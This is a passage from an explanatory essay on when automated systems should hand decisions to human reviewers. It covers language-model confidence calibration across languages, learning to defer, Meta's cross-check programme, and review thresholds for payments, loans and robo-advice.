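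The best way to get a confidence figure from a language model is unclear. A firm can ask the model to state one, or it can read the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" or "no" as its answer. In Hu's tests, the stated figures were better calibrated for every model, although the word probabilities ranked the errors better. But in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that stated figures were the worst calibrated of four methods and word probabilities the best on factual multiple-choice questions in seven languages. A firm should probably test both on its own cases.

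Terranova and colleagues also found that calibration was best in English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful measurement for a platform that uses one threshold worldwide. The researchers tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer, on matched questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points but confidence fell by only 1.8. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The mismatch was worst for content safety in Swahili, where confidence rose by 11.6 points relative to accuracy.

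Those figures may understate the problem, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English items, and the decision models did better on such translations than on human ones. A firm that checks its moderation by machine-translating an English test set may therefore wrongly conclude that it has no language problem. None of these studies tested fraud or credit scores, which depend more on payment records than on text, so their figures shouldn't be applied to finance.

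### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

If a classifier was trained on few Amharic posts, training it on a few thousand more labelled ones should reduce its uncertainty about posts in that language. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the firm collects. For example, if people split evenly over whether a joke is hateful, collecting ten times as many ratings will only confirm the split.

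Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a version of this distinction into a moderation system. Besides yes and no, the language model can answer that the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a video frame is ambiguous, or that the rules don't cover the case. The researchers treat inconclusive evidence as aleatoric uncertainty and send those cases to senior reviewers. They treat gaps in the rules as epistemic uncertainty and use those cases to prompt new guidelines or further training.

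The labels are debatable. A senior reviewer can often find the missing evidence, as Meta's experts did in the Pakistan case, and a gap in the rules closes when someone makes a decision, regardless of how much data there is. The routing is still sensible because a reviewer who receives a post the rules don't cover can only guess, and the next reviewer may guess differently.

The case for sending disputed posts to people at all is less clear. Yadav set the loss at 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrong removal and 0.5 for a review, and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was toxic. If reviewers are perfect, the earlier formulas give a review band from 0.1 to 0.5. A comment that divides the raters evenly is at the top edge of this band, where review and removal have the same expected loss. Compared with the better of keeping or removing a comment,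 review reduces expected loss most when about one rater in six calls the comment toxic.

Yadav's experiment supported this. Yadav asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and counted the comment as uncertain when several answers were borderline. This identified disputed comments fairly well, but choosing cases for review this way reduced costs no more than choosing at random. The model's ordinary confidence was useless for finding disputes but did reduce costs, partly because the model was miscalibrated in a way that happened to put its middle scores near the point where the cheaper automatic action changes. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the six questions no longer identified disputed comments. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) compares the reasons that several AI agents give as well as their verdicts, and reports that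 this finds disputed posts better than measures based on the verdicts alone.

A platform may still want people to make decisions about satire on principle. That is reasonable, but an ordinary confidence score won't identify those posts, and the platform must be willing to spend more on reviewing them than the consequences of error would justify.

### Learning to defer

Sending people the cases where the model is least confident also ignores how accurate people are on those cases. Suppose the model and a fraud analyst each have a 60% chance of being right about one payment. On another payment, the model has an 85% chance and the analyst 99%. A confidence rule sends the analyst the first payment, where she is no more accurate than the model, instead of the second, where she is 14 percentage points more accurate.

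In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed fixing this with learning to defer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method works and why it is hard to use.

1. The firm collects past cases, each with the true outcome and a person's decision.
2. One model, the classifier, predicts the outcome. A second model gives the probability of handing the case to the person.
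3. Each case gets a loss. If the classifier keeps the case, the loss depends on how far its prediction was from the truth. If the person takes it, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, plus a fixed charge *d* for the person's time.
4. Training adjusts both models together to make the expected total loss as small as possible.

The loss on each case is (1 − *s*) × (classifier's loss) + *s* × (person's error + *d*), where *s* is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 otherwise. If *d* is 0.05 and the classifier's loss is its chance of being wrong, sending the first payment to the analyst raises the expected loss by 0.05 and sending the second lowers it by 0.09, so the system learns to send the second.

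Because the two models train together, the classifier can become less accurate on the cases that will be handed to analysts. This improves the combined result in theory, but it makes the classifier's score useless as advice to those analysts. It also puts the firm at risk if the analysts are away and the classifier has to decide every case. The basic method also doesn't account for limited staff time.

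The more serious objection concerns the first step. Leitão and colleagues, some of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, use the example of an online shop whose analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones on which the model is least confident. The shop has no human decisions on the other 95%. Mozannar and Sontag suggested training a second model on the reviewed cases to predict what the analysts would have decided on the rest. This works if the reviewed cases resemble the others, but the shop chose them because the model was less confident about them. The shop also lacks some of the true outcomes, since nobody learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent.

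So the firms most likely to want learning to defer, those that already send their uncertain cases to people, have the wrong data for it. Such a firm could have its analysts review a random sample of ordinary purchases for a few months. They would mostly approve honest customers, but the firm would learn where they do better than the model, and I know of no cheaper way to find out.

Bachar and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training a second model only to predict when the first is wrong. This requires correct answers for a few hundred to a few thousand cases, but no record of what reviewers would have said. On a set of English texts, with GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the best simple confidence rule had an expected cost of $132 and sent 331 cases to review. The second model reduced these to $38 and 148. Trusting the moderator every time would have cost $127, less than using the simple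 rule. The gains were smaller on videos, where three of the nine moderators tested showed none. Bachar and colleagues also assume that reviewers catch every error sent to them, an assumption that learning to defer was meant to remove.

### Who benefits from review

Sending uncertain cases to people can make automated decisions more accurate on average without making them more accurate for every group. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases from each of two groups and gets 900 right in group A and 700 in group B. It gives high confidence scores to 820 cases from group A, 800 of them decided correctly, and to 500 from group B, 350 of them decided correctly. If people decide the rest, the accuracy of the automated decisions rises from 80% to 87% overall. It rises from 90% to 98% in group A but stays at 70% in group B, so the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 28.

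Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that this happens with real models and called it an "insidious failure mode" because the average looks good. It can arise when a model relies on a clue that is usually right but misleads for one group, such as a dialect word that often appears in insults. The model is then confidently wrong about that group, and its mistakes never reach a reviewer. Review worked well for models that were already equally accurate across groups. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, notes that a model's accuracy before it hands over any cases strongly indicates how large the gap will become. The remedy is therefore mostly in training, and Jones and colleagues used a training method that aims to reduce such differences. Madras and colleagues had already added a penalty for unequal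 error rates to the learning-to-defer method.

Jones and colleagues left open whether it is fair for some groups to have more of their cases sent to people. Later studies measured how large such differences can be between languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial models and applied a confidence threshold of 0.9. One model correctly interpreted a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer. Among requests that the models interpreted correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average. For one of the three models, the standard measure of calibration error did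 not detect the difference.

Whether a group is worse off when more of its cases are reviewed depends on what the system would have done without a human reviewer. Extra review inconveniences someone who wants to know the time or pay for shoes, but it protects someone whose post would otherwise be removed automatically.

Giving every language the same share of reviews can keep a confidence score from sending some languages to review more often than others. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models that passed uncertain questions to larger models instead of to people. When a single confidence ranking decided which questions to pass on, the rates for English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu differed by up to 30 points. Equal quotas removed these differences with little loss of overall accuracy, but accuracy still differed between the languages.

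The other response is to hold every language to the same error rate, which takes more staff where the model is weaker. In tests by Du and colleagues, keeping accepted answers 95% accurate meant handing over about 15% of cases in English and 40% in Tamil. A platform that set this target would need far more reviewers per post in Tamil than in English.

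## Extra review for high-stakes posts and accounts

A post that ten people will see can get the same score as one that ten million will see, but a mistake about the second does far more damage. Platforms therefore use signals besides the score to decide which cases people should review first. Meta's cross-check programme also gives some posts and accounts extra reviews before Meta acts against them.

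### Severity, reach and likelihood

Meta says its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, and too much of it on mild or clearly harmless ones. The company now uses the ranking by severity, spread and likelihood described earlier. Meta told the Oversight Board that its software combines these signals into a single score, but did not explain how it weights them.

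One natural method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm from leaving the post up. The figures here are invented.

| Flagged post | Chance of a violation | Harm per 1,000 views if it is one | Expected further views | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Spam | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 30 |
| Call for violence | 0.2 | 50 | 10,000 | 100 |

A queue ordered by expected harm rather than likelihood puts the possible call for violence ahead of the insult, even though the possible call for violence is probably harmless.

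Each input can mislead. Meta's severity ranking, as the Oversight Board describes it, depends on which rule a post seems to break, with hate speech above spam, so a wrong first guess puts the post in the wrong place in the queue. Reach is a poor guide to the harm from a threat against one person, which hardly depends on how many others see it. Reviewers can't undo past views, so only future views should count, but those are hard to predict. TikTok partly avoids the prediction by giving widely viewed videos an extra check, but by then many people have seen them.

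Ranking posts by expected harm also only helps reviewers find harmful posts that the software failed to remove. A harmless news report would rank low even if the software were about to remove it. Finding wrongful removals requires a different ranking, and cross-check includes one.

### How cross-check began

Meta started its cross-check system in 2013, according to *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. When a classifier or a reviewer has judged that a post covered by the system breaks a rule, Meta leaves the post up until someone has looked again. Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) gives the examples of activists who draw attention to violence and journalists who report from conflict zones.

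For years, Meta chose posts for this extra review based on who had posted them. Its staff kept lists of accounts, and until September 2020 most employees could add to them. By October 2021 the lists included about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described the programme, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review that called the favouritism towards listed users "not publicly defensible". Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions, and the Board published its opinion in December 2022. By then Meta had added a second route to extra review, in which an algorithm chooses posts and any account's posts are eligible.

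### Up to five reviews for listed accounts

At the time, Meta called its review process for listed accounts Early Response Secondary Review. A post from one of these accounts could go through five reviews before Meta acted on it.

1. A classifier or a first-line reviewer finds a violation.
2. A regional team, whose members know the local language and context, reviews the post.
3. The Early Response Team, which has more expertise in the rules, reviews it. This is the first stage at which Meta can remove the post.
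4. The same team may review it again with subject experts and with public policy, communications and legal staff.
5. Senior leadership may decide, depending on how serious the consequences are for the company.

If any reviewer finds no violation, the process stops and the post stays up. So the first three stages must all find a violation before Meta can remove a post. Another Meta system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends some cases to several reviewers and follows the majority. The difference between the two rules is large. Suppose three reviewers each independently misjudge 10% of posts.

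| Rule for removal | Violating posts that stay up | Harmless posts that come down |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must find a violation | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must find a violation | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A majority vote reduces both errors. Requiring unanimous agreement almost eliminates wrongful removals but lets through more than a quarter of the violations. If half the posts are violations, unanimity is better than a majority vote only for a firm that considers a wrongful removal at least nine times as bad as a missed violation. Real reviewers are not independent, and later ones on the listed route have more expertise, so the true figures will differ. But each extra stage that can only clear a post still makes removal less likely, whether or not the post is a violation.

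Meta also applied a fuller set of rules to posts from listed accounts. The Early Response Team may leave up a post that breaks a rule if the post is newsworthy or doesn't conflict with the rule's purpose. It can also enforce rules that require context, which first-line reviewers may not apply. Cross-check sent reviewers with these powers only about one in 10,000 of the posts that Meta had marked for enforcement. The Board therefore called it misleading for Meta to say that the same policies apply to everyone. The team did not require its members to have language or regional expertise, and they worked from the regional team's translations and notes.

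The reviews were slow. Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. Final decisions on the listed route took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.

All this time the post remained visible, and people could like and share it. Meta told the Board that most views come while a post is fresh. If, for example, half of a post's remaining views came each day, removing it after five days would prevent only about 3% of its views.

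Meta said the posts with long waits were those it had classed as low in severity. But even a short wait can cause serious harm. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video drew 56 million views in just over a day before Meta removed it. Meta blamed a backlog and confirmed that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

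### Review chosen by an algorithm

General Secondary Review, the other route, begins when Meta finds a violation in a post from any account. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker then decides whether the post should get a second review and where it goes in the queue. It uses five inputs:

- topic sensitivity, which reflects how sensitive or trending the subject is
- enforcement severity, or how drastic the planned action is
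- the probability that the finding is a false positive
- predicted reach
- entity sensitivity, which depends largely on the lists of protected accounts

These inputs roughly reverse the usual ranking by prioritizing removals that would do harm if they were wrong, rather than posts that would do harm if Meta left them up. According to another Oversight Board decision, Meta uses similar factors in a separate queue for correcting removals afterwards. The post about the Taliban, described earlier, waited in such a queue until it was too late.

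The ranker gave the most weight to topic sensitivity and entity sensitivity, so the poster's identity mattered even on this route. The Board also worried about languages that Meta's software handles poorly. If the software can't identify a post's topic, it may not detect that the topic is sensitive.

A contractor or a member of the regional team usually made the final decision. These reviewers overturned the original finding in about 80% of the cases they reviewed around February 2022, and in about 70% from March to May. The high rates are good evidence that the ranker can find mistakes. Because it selects likely mistakes, they don't measure the error rate of Meta's moderation as a whole.

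Many of these cases never got a review. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta applied its original decision. For many authors, the queue therefore only delayed a wrongful removal. If the unreviewed posts were like the reviewed ones, seven or eight in ten of those removals were mistakes. The share may have been lower, since reviewers took the highest-ranked cases first. But a case could also rank low because its author was unknown, which has no bearing on whether the post broke a rule.

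### How the guarantee used up reviewers' time

The same regional teams handled both routes. They had to review posts from listed accounts first and reviewed the ranked queue only in the time left. The Early Response Team worked the same way, so most ranked posts never reached anyone who could apply the exceptions.

Extra review for listed accounts would be a good use of time if those accounts had the most wrongful findings, which they sometimes did. Reviewers overturned between 30% and 90% of findings on this route, depending on the period.

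Suppose 100 posts arrive on the listed route when the listed rate is 30%, and the regional team clears all 30 of the posts that get cleared. The regional team reviews all 100 posts and the Early Response Team reviews the other 70, so 170 reviews prevent 30 wrongful removals, or one for every 5.7 reviews. On the ranked route, 100 reviews prevent 70 to 80, or one for every 1.3 to 1.4. When the listed rate is 90%, however, 110 reviews prevent 90 wrongful removals, slightly better than the ranked route. A flexible system would move reviewers between the queues as the rates changed, but the guarantee kept them on the listed route even when they were finding few mistakes there.

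The comparison counts every mistake equally. Listed accounts often have large audiences, so a mistake about one of their posts can matter more. But the ranker also uses predicted reach, so it could have put those posts near the top without a guarantee.

Meta described the overturn rate as the measure of how well cross-check works, and said it wanted the rate to be high. A low rate means that reviewers are spending their time on the wrong cases. A high rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers also make mistakes. If half the flagged posts are harmless, and a post is removed only when two reviewers who each err 10% of the time agree that it breaks the rules, the overturn rate will be 59%, because reviewers will also clear some violating posts. Requiring a third reviewer to agree would raise it further. The Board found no sign that Meta checked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate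 than its ordinary ones. Yet Meta's own research had found that cross-check exposed users to violating posts for two reasons, delay and wrong overturns.

### Leaving a post up while it waits

A large audience justifies another review much more strongly than it justifies leaving the post up in the meantime. If ten times as many people will see a post, a wrongful removal and a missed violation each do about ten times as much harm. In the earlier example with perfect reviewers, this would widen the review band from scores of 0.025–0.9 to 0.0025–0.99. But whether a post should stay up while it waits depends on the ratio between the two harms, and audience size doesn't change that ratio.

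The ratios that would justify Meta's choices depend on the overturn rates. If reviewers judged correctly, an overturn rate of 30% means 70% of the waiting posts were violations. Leaving all the waiting posts up then makes sense only if a wrongful removal is at least 2.3 times as bad as a missed violation. At an overturn rate of 90%, it makes sense even if a wrongful removal is only a ninth as bad as a missed violation.

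On the ranked route, Meta removed posts that nobody had reviewed in time. If 20% to 30% of them were violations, as in the reviewed cases, removing them makes sense only if a missed violation is at least 2.3 to 4 times as bad as a wrongful removal. So in a period of low overturn rates, Meta treated wrongful removals as the worse error for listed accounts and missed violations as worse for everyone else. The two cases differ somewhat, because a listed post stayed up only until its review, whereas a removal after time ran out was final unless the author appealed. Still, removing the unreviewed ranked posts doesn't fit what Meta had told the Board, which was that preventing wrongful removals was generally the more important aim for cross-checked posts because of the "perception of censorship".

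Meta has made the opposite choice for its banks of images and videos that it has judged to break its rules. It acts automatically on posts that match an item in these banks, but if one item suddenly produces many matches, Meta pauses enforcement for that item until someone reviews it. If the review doesn't happen in time, Meta permanently stops enforcing against the item to avoid removing too much.

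The Board proposed that Meta remove or hide the most severe posts while they waited for review, and slow the spread of others. It also suggested using the overturn rates to decide what to do in the meantime. If reviewers nearly always confirm findings under a particular rule, for example, Meta has little reason to leave such posts up for days.

### Whose stakes count

Meta has a reasonable case for giving some accounts extra protection. When it mistakenly removes a health agency's warning, everyone who needed the information loses it. Classifiers are especially likely to flag posts that share hate speech to condemn it, or that show photographs of a mastectomy. Meta's officials told the Board that mistaken removals during a disaster or political crisis could cut off the flow of information. The programme helped the Pakistani news outlet in the previous section, whose place on the list kept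 a lawful report online until experts could review it.

But the lists also served Meta's interests. They included advertisers and other business partners, and one criterion was how much an account spent with Meta or earned for it. Meta based its highest sensitivity level on the risk that a mistake would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer, whether or not it would harm anyone else. This is the Board's strongest evidence that business concerns shaped the programme, because Meta devised the ranking itself.

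Meta was also much better at finding some candidates than others. One team was responsible for listing all eligible government officials and organisations, but Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders, whom staff added when they happened to know of them. A state's officials could therefore be guaranteed review when the reporters investigating them were not. The Board couldn't tell how often this happened because Meta refused to share the lists, citing its users' privacy.

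The geographical figures are suggestive but weaker evidence. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the entities on the lists and 42% of the posts reviewed on the listed route. They were also Meta's most lucrative region, with about three times Europe's revenue per person and 12 times Asia-Pacific's. Money could explain the pattern, but so could classifiers that flag more posts in English or prominent accounts that post more often.

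The Board thought that Meta should keep lists to protect people whose posts matter for human rights or public debate. It thought Meta could also protect business partners, but separately, so that the two groups didn't compete for the same reviewers. Accounts that repeatedly broke the rules should lose their protection. Platformer called the inequality the real scandal and blamed the shortage of reviewers on the ranked route as well as the lists.

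Meta's best reply is that the two groups can't always be separated completely, because some accounts belong to both. A news publisher, for example, can be both a business partner and a source of important reporting. But this overlap doesn't explain why a company's advertising spending should affect its place on the lists.

Meta's exemptions known as technical corrections were more generous than cross-check. They blocked certain penalties for certain accounts without any review, about a thousand times a day. Meta said it used them mainly for spam and impersonation rules, where its software often misjudged accounts that were very unlikely to break those rules. Exemptions take no reviewer time, but nobody sees the violations they let through unless someone checks a sample. The Board wanted Meta to audit all the exemptions and to ban them for severe violations.

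### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, agreed to study one and refused five. It promised to eliminate the backlog on the listed route and to use reviewers who speak the language wherever possible. It also said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review, although the Board had described waiting posts as fully accessible.

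Meta refused to let users apply for protection or to mark protected accounts publicly, saying that attackers might target such accounts or exploit the system. The Board acknowledged those risks but thought that stronger account security could reduce them. Meta also declined to publish how many views violating posts receive while awaiting review, saying that it already published the prevalence of violations across the platform. But readers can't tell from that figure how many of those views cross-check adds. Security would also be a poor reason to withhold the number, since a total would not identify anyone.

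Meta accepted the advice to analyse overturn rates, but not to let past rates influence new decisions, because that could create a presumption that a post broke the rules. That is some reason not to judge individual posts by their language or country. But Meta has to either leave a post up or restrict it while it awaits review, and leaving it up also presumes that it doesn't break the rules.

In April 2024 Meta renamed the listed route Sensitive Entity Secondary Review but kept the basic design, in which the regional team reviews a post first and an escalation team confirms any violation. The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlog of posts from listed accounts and cut its list of exemptions by more than half. In March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Board how to extend coverage to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Extending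 coverage without adding reviewers would risk bringing the backlog back.

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduces Meta's latest review of its progress on the Board's recommendations. Meta has improved how it runs the lists. It now uses software to recheck accounts that it listed because it had often wrongly acted against them. The software flags those that frequently break the rules so that staff can consider removing them from the list. Regional teams can nominate accounts before elections and other sensitive events. Specialists outside the public policy team, which deals with governments, are checking the list of officials and public bodies. In the first half of 2026 Meta also planned to start training more reviewers with language expertise to apply rules that it had previously left to policy experts.

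Meta has backtracked on the central dispute. In its first response to the Board, it agreed to separate business accounts from those it protects on human rights grounds, wherever possible. By the end of 2025, it was only assessing whether this was feasible, and said it would reconsider once the programme had reached a steady state. It was also still working on a way to measure how long violating posts spend at each stage of review.

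The Board also argued that Meta would not need special lists to protect human rights if it moderated everyone's posts more accurately. Better first decisions would shorten both queues, and Meta began deploying more advanced AI systems for this purpose in 2026. Outsiders still can't tell whether cross-check makes Meta's decisions more accurate. The Board first asked for the programme's error rates in May 2021, in its decision on Donald Trump's suspended accounts. Meta says in its latest review that its systems can now produce figures on wrongful removals, but it will validate them before deciding what to publish.

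## Extra review for high-value financial decisions

A bank knows the size of a payment before it decides, so it can set a separate threshold for each payment. Platforms have to predict how many people will see a post.

### How the amount moves the threshold

If reviewers make no mistakes, the lower threshold is the cost of a review, *r*, divided by the loss from a missed case. If a missed fraud costs the bank the whole amount *A*, a payment is worth reviewing once its probability of fraud exceeds *r*/*A*. If a review costs €5, the threshold is 5% for a €100 payment and 0.05% for a €10,000 payment.

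Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derived the same threshold. They assumed that investigating a transfer and contacting the customer costs the same whether or not the transfer is fraudulent. In their example, an investigation costs €10 and a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so the bank should investigate it.

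A larger payment mainly makes a missed fraud worse, whereas a larger audience makes both kinds of mistake about a post worse. If wrongly blocking an honest payment costs the bank €25 in lost fees and goodwill, whatever the amount, the upper threshold stays at 80%, and larger payments widen the review band only by reducing the lower threshold. Payments below €6.25 have no review band. If reviewers misjudge 10% of payments, the lower threshold rises to about 8.1% for the €100 payment and 0.083% for the €10,000 one.

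Measures that count every mistake equally can therefore favour the wrong model. Höppner and colleagues compared ordinary fraud models with versions trained to minimise the money lost, and gave all of them thresholds that varied with the transaction amount. On 31,763 transactions from a large bank, the cost-trained versions saved an average of €0.62 or €3.25 more per transaction, depending on the type of model. The version that saved the most money overall had the worst F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall.

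### Why firms use fixed amount limits

The formula requires accurate probabilities, and for large payments it relies on very low ones, which are the hardest to check. If payments have a 0.05% chance of fraud, a firm has to follow 20,000 of them to expect ten frauds. A model that ranks payments well by risk may still give probabilities that are several times too high or too low at that level.

A fixed limit on payment value can trigger a review without a model's score. Höppner and colleagues cite a European Central Bank figure that fraud made up 0.041% of the value of European card transactions in 2016. If every payment had that chance of being fraudulent, and a review cost €5, every payment above about €12,200 would be worth reviewing. A fixed limit is also easy to explain to staff and auditors, and it keeps working when the model fails.

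Another simple method uses one score threshold for all amounts. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, weights a missed fraud 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, whatever the amount. The ratio is an assumption for the experiment, not an estimate of real costs. If the scores were true probabilities of fraud, this ratio would put the threshold at about 2%.

The table compares both methods with the amount-dependent rule on four invented payments, again with reviews at €5.

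| Payment | Chance of fraud | Expected loss if let through | Limit of €1,000 | Score above 2% | Amount-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | 3% | €1.80 | Let through | Review | Let through |
| €900 | 10% | €90 | Let through | Review | Review |
| €4,000 | 0.03% | €1.20 | Review | Let through | Let through |
| €15,000 | 0.2% | €30 | Review | Let through | Review |

With the fixed limit, the firm spends €5 to avoid an expected loss of €1.20 on the €4,000 payment but doesn't review the €900 payment, which has an expected loss of €90. The score threshold misses the €15,000 payment. A firm that applied both would review all four payments, twice as many as it should. Fixed, known limits also encourage people to stay below them.

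A firm that doesn't trust its probabilities to the second decimal place could still avoid the worst of these mistakes by dividing payments into a few size ranges, each with its own score threshold.

### Payment desks with seconds to decide

An analyst can't look into a payment while a shopper waits at a checkout, so the bank has to hold the payment, let it through and review it later, or ask the customer.

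Reviewing a transfer after it is complete is worth less because some of the money will be gone. If analysts can recover only a fifth of a fraudulent €10,000 transfer by then, the threshold for review rises from 0.05% to 0.25%. Holding the transfer for review protects the full amount, but if the delay does €15 worth of harm, the total cost of a review is €20 and the threshold is 0.2%. With these figures, holding the transfer is the better choice whenever either kind of review is worthwhile. Later review is still better for card purchases that the shop can refund.

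Asking the customer is the cheapest kind of review. If an automatic message asking whether she made the payment costs 10 cents, it is worth sending even for a €100 payment with a 0.1% chance of fraud. She can review the payment very well if someone has stolen her card details, because she knows what she bought. But if a fraudster has talked her into paying, she will confirm the payment, so the bank needs an analyst who can hold the money and talk to her.

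### Approve, refer or decline

A lender's scoring system typically approves applicants with a low risk of default, declines those with a high risk and refers the rest to an underwriter. The size of the loan affects both thresholds, because a larger loan increases both the lender's potential profit and its potential loss.

Suppose a lender loses half the loan if the borrower defaults and earns a tenth of it otherwise, the same five-to-one ratio as in the German table. An underwriter's review costs €100. If underwriters were always right, the lender should refer an applicant for a €10,000 loan to them when the chance of default is between 2% and 90%. For a €100,000 loan, the range is 0.2% to 99%. For loans below €1,200, the lender should refer nobody and decline anyone whose chance of default is above one in six.

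But underwriters can't always be right. A phone call may settle whether a payment is fraudulent, because it is already fraudulent or honest when the analyst sees it. An underwriter has to predict a default that may depend on whether the borrower loses her job. Checking that her stated income is real and that she has listed all her debts improves the prediction but doesn't make it certain. The true bands are therefore narrower than these.

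The US government runs a large system of this kind for mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures. *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from the US housing department (HUD), explains that the scorecard returns either "Accept" or "Refer". An Accept normally means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review, while a Refer means a qualified underwriter must assess it. The scorecard cannot decline a loan, and lenders are not allowed to accept or deny one based on its assessment alone.

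The lack of an automated decline outcome makes financial sense because wrongly refusing a mortgage-sized loan costs far more than reviewing the application. The Accept outcome is harder to justify on cost, because if underwriters were perfect, it would be worth having them review nearly every mortgage. Accepting without their review makes sense if they add little to the assessment of borrowers who already look safe.

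Some loans that the software accepts must still go to an underwriter. HUD (2013) listed errors in credit reports and problems with eligibility among the reasons. It then added every loan for which the borrower's credit score was below 620 and debt payments took more than 43% of income. Like a fixed limit on the amount, this fixed limit on risk can treat nearly identical cases differently. A borrower with a score of 619 and a ratio of 44% got a manual review, while one with a score of 621 and the same ratio might not have. UHM's *FHA Manual Underwriting Job Aid*, a lender's guide for its staff, adds cases in which the software can't evaluate some of the information. That is a better reason for review than a middling score, because the underwriter can consider information that the software can't.

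Lenders have more freedom outside such schemes. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, notes that each bank decides how much weight to give scores and where in the process to use them.

Lenders also let staff override a score. In a low-side override, the lender approves an applicant whose score is too low, for example because she missed payments only while in hospital. In a high-side override, it rejects an applicant whose score is high enough. An older article on credit scoring in Perspectives warned that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policy. If loan officers approve a fifth of the applicants whose scores are too low, the lender should probably change the scoring system or the threshold instead of relying on overrides.

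The article also warned that a lender may be discriminating unlawfully if it gives one applicant a second look but not a similar one, even if it scores both alike. It recommended that lenders write guidelines explaining which factors call for judgment in second reviews, and apply them consistently. ACES's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) reproduces text from HUD's handbook that requires a written explanation in one such situation. If the software finds a loan ineligible for a reason the lender can't correct in the system, the underwriter may still treat the loan as accepted, but must resolve the problem under FHA rules and explain how on the loan's summary form.

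A written reason lets a supervisor compare one override with another, but it doesn't show that the override was right. The field experiments with loan officers discussed under automation bias address whether overrides are right.

### When an automated adviser needs a person

Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, have no score like the probability of fraud, so they need other signs that a case is hard. *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018) describes the usual process. The client enters an amount and answers questions about their goals, risk tolerance and how long they want to invest. The software recommends a portfolio and, if the client accepts it, may send the orders straight to a broker. It later trades to keep the portfolio close to its original mix of assets.

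The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, has issued guidelines for these services. According to the trade publication WealthBriefingAsia, the guidelines call for software that finds and resolves contradictory answers, and for "knock-out questions" that screen out unsuitable investors, such as people who mainly want to preserve their capital. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Client Profiling* also requires a process for resolving inconsistent answers.

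A knock-out answer works like a decline in lending, because no portfolio on offer would suit the client. A contradiction works like a referral. Someone who wants high returns but says he would sell after a 5% fall may have misread a question or may not understand what he is buying. The service can ask him again, and if his second answer is no clearer, a human adviser can find out which it is. The contradiction is a useful trigger for review because the service detects it before recommending anything.

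Checking a client's answers for inconsistencies won't catch answers that are consistent but wrong, such as those of someone who overstates his experience throughout. Bird & Bird's *Consultation by MAS on the provision of robo-advisory services in Singapore* describes a proposal that relied heavily on such checks. It would have let some services advise without full information about a client's finances, as long as they could show that their threshold questions filtered out unsuitable people.

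Singapore also uses the client's circumstances to trigger extra review when human representatives give advice. Mondaq's *MAS publishes response to feedback received* describes rules for "Vulnerable Clients", a group defined partly by education. A supervisor must review the documents and call the client back before the transaction proceeds. According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS responds to feedback from consultation on enhancing pre- and post-transaction safeguards*, MAS has decided to make these checks requirements instead of guidelines, and representatives must formally declare that they have assessed whether the client is a Vulnerable Client. MAS also plans extra measures for representatives with weaker compliance records.

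An automated service could use the same trigger to decide which clients to refer to a human. The amount at stake is not enough on its own, because a loss of €5,000 may ruin one client and barely affect another, and a client who doesn't understand the product can't check the recommendation.

### AI agents that spend and trade

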